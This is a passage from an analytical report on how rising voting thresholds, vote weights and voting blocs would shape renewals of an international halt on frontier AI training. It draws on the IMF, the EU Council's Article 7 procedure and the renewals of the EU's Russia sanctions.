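The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and gives its 191 members votes roughly in line with the money they subscribe. Its Board of Governors usually decides by simple majority, but important decisions need 70% or 85% of all votes. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* require 70% to set the interest and charges on loans, for example, and 85% to change members' subscriptions or create more special drawing rights, the IMF's reserve asset. A table from the IMF's legal department lists a threshold of 70% for suspending a member's voting rights and 85% for expelling it.

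Opponents need more than 30% of the votes to block a decision that requires 70%, and more than 15% to block one that requires 85%. The United States has 16.49% of the votes and Japan, the next largest holder, has 6.14% (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The United States is therefore the only member that can block an 85% decision alone. To block a 70% decision it needs at least three partners, because even with Japan and China it has only 28.7%.

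Petróczy calculated each member's share of Banzhaf power at every threshold from 50% to 87%, and the American share follows the same pattern as A's. At a 50% threshold, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. At 85% it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany. These four score the same because almost any group that only just reaches 85% would fall short if it lost one of them. But the United States can defeat a decision alone, since the other members hold only 83.5% of the votes. If Japan alone refuses, almost 94% of the votes are still in favor and the decision passes.

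Power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58% the United States has 16.94% of the power, close to its 16.49% of the votes. Petróczy concludes that governments negotiating over weights should also pay attention to the threshold. A rising threshold makes this harder because members agree on one set of weights and then use it at four different thresholds. Weights that match the power they confer in March will not do so in January or July.

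The original Articles, in the US statutes published by GovInfo, required a four-fifths majority to change subscriptions, so blocking a change took more than 20% of the votes. The 1944 schedule gave the United States 31% of all subscriptions. Its share has since fallen well below 20%, so it would have lost its veto over these changes if the threshold had not been raised to 85%.

The veto is also unlikely to disappear soon. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in subscriptions, but the percentage is the same for every member. Voting shares should therefore hardly change, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

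The US Congress can use the American veto even when the president supports a change. In 2010, IMF members adopted reforms that gave China, India and other emerging economies more say, and expected them to take effect in 2012. The Express Tribune (2015) reported that Congress withheld its approval until December 2015. This delayed by three years a change that most of the world's governments had accepted. In a frontier-AI state whose constitution gives the legislature a say over renewals, the legislature could end a halt in the same way, even if the president wanted to continue it.

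### The IMF's emergency suspension

The IMF also has an emergency rule with a renewal vote. Under Article XXVII of its Articles of Agreement, the Executive Board, the smaller body that runs the Fund day to day, may suspend certain provisions for up to a year if an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten the Fund's activities. These include the conditions for using the Fund's money and the rules on repaying it. The suspension needs 85% of all votes.

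Only the full Board of Governors can extend the suspension beyond the first year, again with 85% of the votes and for at most two more years. It must first find that the emergency continues. The Executive Board can end the suspension at any time by a simple majority of the votes.

As in Ackerman's escalator, the measure lapses unless its supporters win a vote, and a minority can prevent the extension. But under this rule the threshold is already 85% at the start, so the United States can stop a suspension from beginning. A veto state that objected from the outset would have blocked the suspension then, so no extension ever depends on its consent. Unlike the escalator, the rule also sets an absolute limit of three years on the suspension, the kind of limit that Ackerman criticized in the Polish constitution.

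In the five-member council, B, C, D and E can start a halt in January over A's objections and renew it in March, but not in May. If everyone knows that A's position will not change, they also know in January that the halt will last four months. Companies in A could keep their staff and hardware ready until it ends. A rule like the IMF's would avoid this predictable lapse, but only because the other four could not have started the halt without A. In an emergency, a four-month halt may well be better than no halt.

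### When a vote can never matter

A state can also have votes but no power. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. As Kovács and colleagues recount, Steven Brams and Paul Affuso pointed out in 1976 that Luxembourg had no power under this rule.

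Luxembourg's single vote could decide the result only if the other members had cast exactly 11 votes in favor. That was impossible because all the other weights were even numbers.

Twelve of 17 votes is about 71%. Had the EEC used a rising threshold with the usual four steps, the quotas would have been 9, 11, 12 and 14. Luxembourg's vote could have decided the outcome at 9 or 11, if the other states had cast exactly 8 or 10 votes in favour, but never at 12 or 14. None of the three largest states could have blocked alone at 9, 11 or 12, but at 14 each could have, because losing its four votes would have left only 13. Belgium and the Netherlands could also have blocked together at 14.

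A smaller example from Petróczy and Csató shows that a member can gain, lose and regain power as a threshold rises. Three members have four, two and one votes. At a quota of four, the largest member decides alone. At five, it needs the support of either other member, so the smallest has as much power as the middle one. At six, the two larger members need only each other, so the smallest is again irrelevant. At seven, all three have a veto.

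A small state's treaty negotiators should therefore ask for its voting power to be calculated at every step of the schedule, because a guarantee of "at least one vote" may give the state some influence at one step and none at a later one.

### Two conditions at once

The Council of the EU now uses a double majority. A proposal needs the support of 55% of the member states, which is 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Failing either condition blocks the proposal, so any 13 states can block it, however small they are, as can a group of at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

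States can block a proposal by number or by population. On the 2022 population figures that Petróczy and Csató use, the 13 smallest members together have less than 10% of the EU's people but can still defeat a proposal. Germany, France, Ireland and Estonia can also defeat one because they have just over 35%.

The IMF uses a double majority for its most serious decisions. Expelling a member requires a majority of the governors with 85% of the votes, and amending the IMF's Articles requires three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. With 191 members, three-fifths means 115, so any 77 members can block an amendment. The 77 smallest members together have less than 7% of the votes, well short of the 15% they would need if only votes counted.

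A second condition can only add ways to block. If the five-member council also requires three members to vote yes, A and B can no longer impose a halt by themselves in January or renew it in March, which protects the smaller states. But A keeps its veto in May and B keeps its veto in July. Every group that reaches 70 or 80 votes already has at least three members, so the number of winning groups stays at eight and then five. Adding a count of states to a weighted threshold therefore will not prevent a large state from ending a halt alone.

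Petróczy and Csató calculated the effects of changing the EU's two thresholds, varying the population threshold from 51% to 80% and the required number of states from 11 to 20.

| States required | Population required | Groups that win |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 57% | 30.1% |
| 14 | 61% | 20.8% |
| 15 (current rule) | 65% | 13.2% |
| 17 | 60% | 8.4% |
| 17 | 72% | 4.2% |

The rule with 17 states and 60% of the population comes from a Franco-German working group, which in 2023 proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. This rule would strongly favor small countries, because it raises the number of states required and lowers the population required. Large countries usually benefit from the reverse, and a high population threshold combined with a low number of states can make power even more unequal than the populations are.

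When both thresholds move in the same direction, relative power barely changes. Requiring 17 states and 72% of the population would cut the share of winning groups by two-thirds, yet no country's Shapley-Shubik index would fall by more than about 3% of its present value. If the thresholds were lowered to 14 states and 61%, the largest fall would be Spain's, at only 2%. Governments that look only at their relative power might therefore accept steeply rising double-majority thresholds without noticing how much harder renewals become.

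These figures suggest that drafters of a rising double majority can choose which states gain blocking power. If only the population threshold rises, large states become able to block renewal first. Without the four-state minimum, Germany, with 18.59% of the population, could block alone once the threshold reached 82%. Raising only the required number of states favors the many small states instead. Raising both together roughly preserves the balance between large and small states and makes renewal harder for everyone.

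New members also shift the balance of power, even if the thresholds don't change. Kovács and colleagues find that if six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, the smallest present members would gain power although their share of the total would shrink. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also joined, every present member would have less power than it has today. A council on AI that started with a few frontier-AI states and their allies would need to redo its calculations each time it admitted others.

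### What weights a council on AI might use

The simplest option is one vote per state, as in the 15-member council. States with frontier AI developers may refuse to join on those terms, because states without any could outvote them.

Weighting votes by population would favor countries for reasons that have little to do with AI. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, and the United States has about 4%. In a council of all states, neither India nor China could alone block a decision that required 80% of the weighted vote, but together they could block one that required 70%.

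A council could also tie votes to budget contributions, as the IMF does. Inspections cost money, and Petróczy cites work by Brock Blomberg and Lawrence Broz suggesting that rich countries contribute more willingly when their contributions bring them votes. If a council on AI copied the IMF's present weights, no single state could block a renewal at any of the four thresholds. To block one at 80%, the United States would need the support of Japan, China, Germany, France or Britain, or of several smaller states.

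Weighting votes by computing power would give the most say to the states that a halt affects most. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

With 72% of the votes, the United States could block a decision at all four votes, since each threshold is above 28%, and could pass any decision that needs 72% or less. In January, March and May it could adopt, renew or end the halt by itself, however the other members voted. In July it would need another 8% of the votes to renew the halt, which China alone could provide, but it could still end the halt alone. The rising threshold therefore gives the other members a say only over the July renewal.

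| Basis for the votes | Largest member's share | Threshold above which it can block alone | First of the four votes it can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, 15 members | 6.7% | 93.3% | none |
| IMF votes | 16.5% (United States) | 83.5% | none |
| EU population, without the four-state minimum | 18.6% (Germany) | 81.4% | none |
| Five-member council | 40% (A) | 60% | May |
| AI computing power since 2022 | 72% (United States) | 28% | January |

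The American share is still growing. The United States acquired 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures. If its share of the total reached 80%, it could decide all four votes alone.

China's share depends heavily on what one counts. 何 reports that it has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner instead of location, estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI also found that China had 15% in May 2025 by an older measure that covered only large computing clusters. China could not block alone at an 80% threshold on any of these figures. But it would need partners with just over 2% of the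 votes if it had 18%, and more than 15% if it had 5%, so its diplomats would care a great deal about how shares are counted.

Smuggling further complicates the count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. China could claim votes for those chips only by admitting that it had them. The admission might help a monitoring agency, but China seems unlikely to make it in exchange for votes.

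These weights would also create bad incentives. A state could gain votes by building more data centers, even though the council's purpose is to halt AI training. It could also reduce a rival's votes by refusing to sell it chips. American export controls already affect how much computing power other countries have, so under this rule they would also affect those countries' votes.

A council could make the weights less unequal instead of dropping them. Suppose the United States and China belong to the 15-member council, and the other 13 members share the remaining 18% of computing power equally. If each state's weight were the average of its share of computing power and an equal one-fifteenth, the United States would have 39% and China 8%. The United States would then be in almost the same position as state A, unable to block alone in January or March but able to in May. Weights proportional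 to the square root of computing power would give China 12% and the United States 31%, which is still just enough for the United States to end the halt alone at the 70% stage.

A double majority of states and computing power would not solve this problem either, because from January onward the United States alone could prevent the computing-power condition from being met. To prevent any one state from blocking an 80% renewal, a council would have to cap each state at 20% of the votes under any weighted condition. On today's figures, that would give the United States less than a third of the weight its computing power implies.

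## States that vote as blocs

A cap on each state's voting weight does not prevent states that always vote together from blocking a renewal. If renewal requires 80% of the votes, four states with 6% each can block it, just as one state with 24% could.

A bloc is a group of states that always cast the same vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, model it as a single voter holding all its members' votes. Members of a one-off coalition agree to vote together on only one renewal. States can also vote the same way without any agreement, because each wants the halt to continue. These cases look the same in a voting record until one government changes its mind. If that government merely shared the others' view, only its own vote changes, but if it belongs to a bloc, either all of the bloc's votes change or none do, depending on whether it can persuade its partners.

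### Three blocs in the 15-member council

Suppose the 15 states belong to three blocs with six, five and four members.

| Vote | Quota | Blocs needed to pass | Power to prevent: bloc of six | Bloc of five | Bloc of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | any two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| March | 9 | any two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| May | 11 | six and five | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| July | 12 | all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

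In January and March any two blocs can carry the vote, since even the two smallest have nine votes between them. In May the quota is 11, which the blocs of six and five can reach together but not without each other. Each therefore has a veto, while the four governments in the smallest bloc cannot affect the result. In July the quota rises to 12, one more than the two larger blocs have together, so the bloc of four has a veto too.

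The first increase in the threshold changes nothing, but the last gives a veto to four governments whose votes previously could not affect the outcome. If the May vote required two-thirds instead of 70%, the quota would be ten and only the bloc of six would have a veto. After July, raising the quota to 15 would make no difference, because renewal already requires the votes of every bloc.

Blocs also change the chance that a halt survives. The table shows the earlier survival calculation repeated with each bloc counted as one voter, first with an 80% chance of support at each vote and then with 50%.

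| Vote | 80% support, 15 independent states | 80% support, three blocs | 50% support, 15 independent states | 50% support, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 99.6% | 89.6% | 50% | 50% |
| March | 98.2% | 89.6% | 30.4% | 50% |
| May | 83.6% | 64.0% | 5.9% | 25% |
| July | 64.8% | 51.2% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| All four | 53.0% | 26.3% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

At 80% support, bloc voting halves the chance that the halt survives. At 50% support, it doesn't change the chance that the January vote passes, but it makes every later vote more likely to pass and the July renewal about seven times as likely.

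Blocs make the number of yes votes vary more. With 80% support, the average is 12 yes votes, well above what January and March require, so more variation mostly lowers the chance of renewal. With 50% support, the average is only 7.5, so the count can reach 12 only if it varies widely. Twelve governments deciding separately will rarely all vote the same way, but three blocs do so fairly often. For the July vote, the two effects balance at about 73% support.

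These figures assume each bloc has an 80% chance of voting yes, but that chance depends on how the bloc decides its vote. If each of the 15 governments has an 80% chance of favoring the halt at each vote, and a bloc votes yes when more than half of its members do, the halt survives all four votes 55% of the time. This is slightly more than with no blocs, because the majority in each bloc also determines how its doubters vote. If a bloc instead votes yes only when all its members favor the halt, a July renewal needs all 15 governments and has a 3.5% chance.

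Even under the majority rule, blocs let fewer governments end the halt. The bloc of four votes for renewal only if at least three of its members favor it, so two members who don't can turn the whole bloc against it. In July those two governments would be enough to end the halt, whereas without blocs it would take four.

### When joining a bloc adds to a state's power

A state that joins a bloc gives up its freedom to vote alone and gains some say over its partners' votes. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two ways a bloc can form. In an annexation, one voter takes over others' votes and uses them for its own ends, as when a shareholder buys other shareholders' shares. In an alliance, the members join by consent and agree on a rule for deciding how the bloc votes.

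The power of a state that votes as part of a bloc is its power inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's power in the full council, both on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. In a council of six equal members where four votes carry a decision, each member starts with a power of 0.31. If three of them form a bloc, its vote decides the result in seven out of eight cases. If the bloc settles its position by majority, each of its members decides that position half the time. Each member's power therefore rises to half of 0.875, or 0.44, while each outsider's power falls to 0.125.

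A bloc's internal voting rule matters as much as its size. If the same three states vote yes only when all three are in favor, each has a power of 0.22, less than it had alone.

By the same formula, the outsiders in this example should form their own bloc. A decision then needs both blocs, and each of the six members has a power of 0.25. That is twice what the outsiders had, but all six members have less power than before the first bloc existed, and neither bloc can gain by disbanding alone.

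A bloc of two states can never increase the power of both, but adding a third can make all three more powerful. Felsenthal and Machover prove that this happens if two of the states are equally powerful, the third is no stronger, and the third's vote would still matter after the other two had combined.

Garrett and Tsebelis used blocs to criticize power indices. By one published calculation, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece together had 32% of the total power in the EU Council of the 1990s when voting separately, but would have only 25% as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why those governments would ever combine. Felsenthal and Machover reply that a state should care about its own influence on the result, not its share of total power, because the total also changes when a bloc forms. If the bloc used a suitable internal voting rule, Italy's power would rise from 0.11 to 0.18 and Greece's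 from 0.06 to 0.09.

Some blocs would weaken at least one member whatever internal rule they adopted. Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have slightly more power as a bloc than the sum of their separate powers, but no internal rule would leave both Germany and the Netherlands at least as strong as they were alone. A frontier-AI state with a large weighted vote could face the same problem. An internal rule that protected its influence might give smaller partners too little say to make joining worthwhile, unless the state offered them something else in return.

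In *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, Leech and Leech (2004) look for the bloc size that gives each member the most power in a legislature of 100 that decides by simple majority. With only one bloc, the best size is 13, which gives each member a power of 0.19, compared with about 0.08 if nobody forms a bloc. In a larger bloc, each member's influence over the bloc's position shrinks faster than the bloc's power grows. A rival bloc of 20 raises the best size to 31 and cuts each member's power to 0.14. When two very large blocs face each other, independents can have more power than members of either bloc, because the blocs' votes cancel out and the independents decide the result.

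### Recruiting partners as the threshold rises

Leech and Leech assume a simple majority throughout, so their optimal bloc sizes do not apply to the later renewals, but the multiplication formula works at any quota. Suppose two rival frontier-AI states in the 15-member council each lead a bloc of five that decides its vote by majority, and the other five states are unaligned.

| Penrose-Banzhaf power | January | March | May | July |
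|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of either bloc | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Unaligned state | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In January an unaligned state has as much power as a bloc member. If the blocs disagree, a renewal needs the votes of three of the five unaligned states in January and four in March. From May a renewal fails whenever the blocs disagree, so an unaligned state's vote can affect the result only if both blocs want to renew. A rising threshold therefore gives unaligned states a new reason to join a bloc.

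The leading state's incentives also change. The next table shows the power to prevent for a state that fully controls one to four of the 15 votes, including its own, while the other states vote independently.

| Votes it controls | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.91 | just under 1 | 1 |

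In January, every additional partner helps a leader that wants to end the halt. By July, the first partner brings most of the benefit, and a fifth vote would add nothing. These figures assume that each state outside the group is equally likely to vote for or against the halt, so they overstate the power of small groups. If the other 12 states firmly favor the halt, a leader with three votes still loses in July and needs a fourth. A leader that wants the halt to continue needs more partners at each vote.

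### Aid and favors in exchange for votes

A leading state can win partners by paying them. If 12 of the 15 governments favor the halt and three frontier-AI states oppose it, the opponents would have to win over five supporters to defeat it in January, four in March, two in May and one in July. In July, any of the 12 supporters could also demand payment to keep supporting it.

The best evidence that governments pay for influence in this way comes from the UN Security Council, which also has 15 members and needs nine votes to act, provided none of its five permanent members uses its veto. The other ten seats rotate, with two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received during their terms with what the same countries received at other times. American aid rose by 59% during a term and UN aid by 8%. The increase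 was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more, and its timing closely matched when each country joined and left the Council.

In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland examined 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that countries on the UN Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions with their loans. They attribute this to the IMF's major shareholders wanting influence over the Council.

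Neither result proves that a government changed its vote because of the money. A donor might pay for goodwill and get nothing, or reward a country that would have voted its way anyway. But the timing is hard to explain unless donors thought the seat was worth paying for. A seat on a council that could halt AI training would probably be worth more to a frontier-AI state than an ordinary Security Council seat is to a donor. Such a state could also offer chips or access to its models as well as aid.

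A state with a veto can also start the bargaining itself. Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, often blocked EU initiatives early and then bargained for concessions or money in return for lifting its veto, according to European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025). The tactic worked only where the EU needed unanimity, mainly in foreign policy. A rising threshold would make the tactic available to more governments with each renewal.

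### Article 7 and the promise between Hungary and Poland

Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out the steps for disciplining a member that breaches the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The Council can first find a "clear risk" of a serious breach by a four-fifths majority of its members. The European Council, where heads of government meet, can then find that a serious and persistent breach exists, but only unanimously. After that, a qualified majority is enough to suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, according to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*.

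The required majority rises between the first finding and the second, although neither is a renewal. The accused state has no vote at either step, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* excludes it from the count, which leaves 26 states. Four-fifths of 26 is 20.8, so the first step needs 21 votes and any six states can block it. The second step requires unanimity, so a single state can block it by voting no but not by abstaining.

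The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017. Within days, Orbán promised that Hungary would be an "insurmountable roadblock" and said there was therefore no point in starting, according to DW's *Hungary will block punitive action on Poland* (2017). On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament triggered the procedure against Hungary. The Polish foreign ministry declared the same day that Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary, Andrew Rettman reported in EUobserver. The two foreign ministers later met and "mutually assured each other" of support, according to the Hungarian government's *Hungary will not vote through any sanctions against Poland*.

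Each government could not vote in its own case but could vote in the other's, so excluding the accused state did not stop them from protecting each other. The bargain also required little of either government. Neither had to make concessions at home, and neither had to cast the promised vote, because no case reached the second step. Frontier-AI states could make the same arrangement in a council on AI that voted on each of them separately and excluded only the state concerned.

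The state protecting Hungary also changed over time. Pőcze (2026) writes in *The EU vs Hungary* that Poland's support for Orbán made unanimity impossible at first, and Slovakia's did so later. When unanimity is required, any one of the other 26 member states can block the decision.

The Polish and Hungarian promise cannot explain why the first step also failed, since blocking that step took six refusals. Pőcze gives other reasons for the EU's inaction, including a lack of political will and the protection that Orbán's party long enjoyed from the European People's Party (EPP), the main center-right group in the European Parliament. European Pravda reports that some governments feared setting a precedent that might later be used against them. This fear has a similar but weaker effect than the promise, and it requires no agreement between states. Even rival frontier-AI states could easily share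 it, since halting one developer's training makes it easier to justify halting the next one's.

In May 2025, 20 governments signed a declaration condemning new Hungarian measures against LGBT+ people, one fewer than the four-fifths majority required for the first step. Bulgaria, Croatia, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia did not sign, and six is the minimum needed to block. Signing a declaration is not the same as voting, however, and European Pravda thought Poland and Romania might eventually support sanctions.

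EU rules sometimes let governments that want to act despite a veto go ahead as a smaller group. Corbett (2026), in *What can be done if a single government seeks to paralyse the EU*, points out that this does not help against a member that violates the rule of law, because the others cannot suspend its rights as a smaller group. After a failed renewal in the 15-member council, the states in favor would face the same difficulty. They could keep halting training on their own territory, but probably not in the states that had refused.

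The Hungarian case looks likely to end without a vote on sanctions. Orbán lost power in 2026. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were on course to close the procedure, with a final decision expected in early 2027. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that the country no longer breaches EU values, though the new prime minister's party belongs to the same political family.

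### The Luxembourg veto

Governments can also promise to support one another before anyone knows who will need it. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from the Council of the then six-member community, with the unspoken aim of preventing majority voting. The Luxembourg Compromise ended the boycott in January 1966. The other five states agreed to try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept when "very important interests" were at stake. France maintained that discussion must go on until there was unanimity. They never resolved the difference, but the Council decided almost everything by consensus for the next two decades.

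The editorial *Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017), in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, argues that a narrower practice survived after majority voting became normal in the late 1980s, in which a few governments remained informally committed to supporting any member of the group that invoked a vital interest. France and Britain were at the center, with Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece also involved, and together they could usually form a blocking minority. A single government could then stop a decision even if none of its partners objected to the substance. In 1999 Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights, and France and Britain backed Spain against one on air safety.

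As the renewal threshold rises, fewer states are needed to block renewal by voting together. By July, four states in the 15-member council could give each other an effective veto by agreeing to all vote no whenever one of them objects. If each government independently has an 80% chance of favoring renewal, this agreement would lower the chance of passing the July vote from 65% to 34%.

By the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, this arrangement seems to reduce its members' power, since it resembles the unanimous bloc of three whose members lost power by combining. States may accept it anyway if they care much more about stopping unwelcome decisions than about passing welcome ones. The real promise was also narrower than the one in this calculation. It covered only vital interests, and the partners judged for themselves whether one was at stake. In 1982 France and Ireland refused to back Britain because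 its complaint had nothing to do with the decision it wanted to block. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, explored using the veto against Jean-Claude Juncker's nomination as Commission president. President François Hollande of France answered that the choice did not determine any country's future.

A frontier-AI state would find it much easier to argue that a halt on its leading industry affects a vital interest, but it is less clear whether it could find enough partners. The editorial leaves open how Britain's departure from the EU affects the promise. The other five states have roughly 31% of the EU's population. Blocking a decision requires more than 35%, so they would now need another sizable member, such as Poland.

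The editorial traces the practice to the EU's limited ability to make a government carry out a decision it rejects. In September 2015 ministers outvoted Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic to impose a scheme for relocating refugees among the member states. None of the four invoked the Luxembourg veto. Slovakia's prime minister said he would not apply the quotas, and Hungary and Slovakia went to court. Hardly any member state carried out the decision, even among those that had voted for it.

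## What has happened when a few states could end a measure

The refugee relocation scheme needed only a qualified majority, but any one of the 27 governments can end the EU's sanctions on Russia by voting against renewal.

Votes like this give some evidence of how governments use the power to end a measure, but only at the highest level of a rising threshold. The councils described below require the same majority at every renewal, and one state can block from the start. Their record therefore cannot show whether governments become more cautious as the threshold rises, as Ackerman hoped they would.

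A fixed threshold also means that every state with a veto could have stopped the measure at the start and chose not to. Hungary let the EU impose sanctions in 2022 and only later threatened to end them. In the 15-member council, up to seven states may have opposed the halt in January, and any four of them can end it in July. Measures might therefore lapse more often under a rising threshold than these cases suggest.

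The EU Council, the UN Security Council and the IMF do not raise the threshold from one renewal to the next. The rising thresholds in South Africa, Kenya, and Trinidad and Tobago apply to national parliaments. A less prominent international organization may have adopted a rising threshold.

### The EU's sanctions on Russia

The EU has two main sets of sanctions on Russia. Economic sanctions, which date from 2014, restrict trade, finance, energy and technology. Individual listings freeze the assets of named people and organizations and ban the people from traveling to the EU. Until 2026 the Council had to renew both sets unanimously every six months, and a single vote against renewing the listings would have lifted the sanctions on everyone listed.

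One government's abstention does not by itself block a renewal. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, explains that a government can abstain from a foreign policy decision and declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that the decision commits the EU. The decision fails only if the governments that do this make up at least a third of the member states and have at least a third of the EU's population.

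In March 2025 Hungary asked the other governments to remove nine names from the sanctions list, including Mikhail Fridman, a co-founder of Russia's largest private bank. Negotiators agreed to remove three of the nine, according to TVP World's *EU renews sanctions on Russian individuals and entities*. The three were Russia's sports minister, a businessman, and the sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov. A fourth person was removed because the legal case against him was weak. The list then had about 2,400 entries, so Hungary obtained the removal of about one in 800 in return for renewal.

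Six months later Slovakia wanted Usmanov and Fridman removed from the list, and Hungary suggested removing four more oligarchs, officials told RFE/RL. The other 25 governments opposed what they called "political delistings" and kept the matter off the ambassadors' agenda until 12 September, three days before the list expired. Russian drones had entered Poland on 10 September, which strengthened their case. According to The Kyiv Independent's *EU renews Russia sanctions despite pushback from Hungary, Slovakia*, the Council renewed the list on the 12th, without removing any of the six. The only living person removed was a businessman who had won a case in the EU's General Court in June, according to Babel's *The European Union has extended personal sanctions against Russians. Except for one*.

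They tried again in March 2026 and held up the renewal until the deadline, according to Polskie Radio's *EU prolongs individual Russia sanctions for six months* (2026). Kostina and Tyshchenko (2026) reported in *EU extends personal sanctions over Russian aggression, with some exceptions* that two living people came off the list, but Usmanov and Fridman stayed on it.

Orbán's defeat in 2026 removed one of the two governments behind these demands. In June, for the first time, the EU renewed the economic sanctions for 12 months instead of six. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) attributed the unanimous vote to the change of government in Hungary, though by then Bulgaria was holding up the next package of sanctions. The economic sanctions now run until 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's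 diplomatic service (EEAS).

The individual listings came up for renewal again in September 2026. At the start of the month, Slovakia blocked a proposal to renew them for 12 months, according to *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (Machová, 2026). France then backed Slovakia's demand to remove Usmanov. On 12 September, *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* (Zoria, 2026) reported that the ambassadors had failed to agree and had one meeting left before the list expired. Two days later, the EU extended the listings by seven days to gain time, according to *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (HNonline.sk, 2026).

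On 22 September the governments agreed to remove Usmanov and Fridman from the list and to extend the remaining listings, more than 3,000, for three years, until 22 September 2029. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, called the deal a "difficult compromise", according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026).

France and Luxembourg each had their own reasons for intervening. Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) reports that France intervened for Usmanov in exchange for the pardon of a French citizen convicted in Azerbaijan. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) also links his removal to a prisoner release. Luxembourg intervened for Fridman, who had sued the country for a huge sum.

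A year earlier, both France and Luxembourg had been among the 25 governments opposing political delistings. Each had since acquired a separate interest that its vote could serve, though neither appears to have changed its mind about sanctions on Russia in general. It is therefore hard to predict who will bargain over a measure by counting the governments that oppose it in principle, especially when the measure comes up for renewal every six months.

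Latvia strongly opposed the two removals, and its objections had delayed the deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). In the end Belgium abstained, and Latvia reportedly planned to as well. Latvia had the same veto as France but found it much less useful, because using it would have ended the sanctions on everyone on the list. When a measure lapses unless renewed, a veto gives the most bargaining power to governments that can tolerate a lapse, or can convince the others that they can.

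None of these four renewals failed, although the last one needed the extra week. In return for conceding the removals, the supporters avoided five more votes on the listings before September 2029. Those votes would have come at six-month intervals, and any government could have made new demands at each one.

### Moving the frozen Russian assets to a majority vote

The EU stopped relying on unanimous renewals for the largest item in the sanctions. In 2022 it had frozen about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets within its jurisdiction, and all 27 governments had to agree every six months to keep them frozen. On 12 December 2025 the Council banned the transfer of these assets, using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a qualified majority to take emergency economic measures. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute on European policy, describes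 the change as "a bold legal workaround".

Ambassadors had agreed on the plan the day before by a "very clear majority", according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the procedure also bypassed the European Parliament, and linked the decision to fears that the United States might seek control of the money and use it in a peace settlement. Hungary and Slovakia together have less than 5% of the EU's population, so they were far from a blocking minority under the new rule.

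Article 2 of *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the assets or reserves of Russia's central bank. The preamble calls the ban temporary and provides for an annual review, but it sets conditions for ending the ban instead of a date. Russia must stop its war and pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic consequences for the EU. Russia's actions must also objectively no longer pose a serious risk of severe economic difficulties. The Council of the EU would then amend the regulation on a proposal from the European Commission.

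Before December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russian assets ended unless every government agreed to continue it. It now continues unless a qualified majority acts to end it, so a blocking minority can keep the assets frozen. The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine* (2025) gives the requirement as 15 states with over 55% of the population, but the Council's ordinary rule requires 65%.

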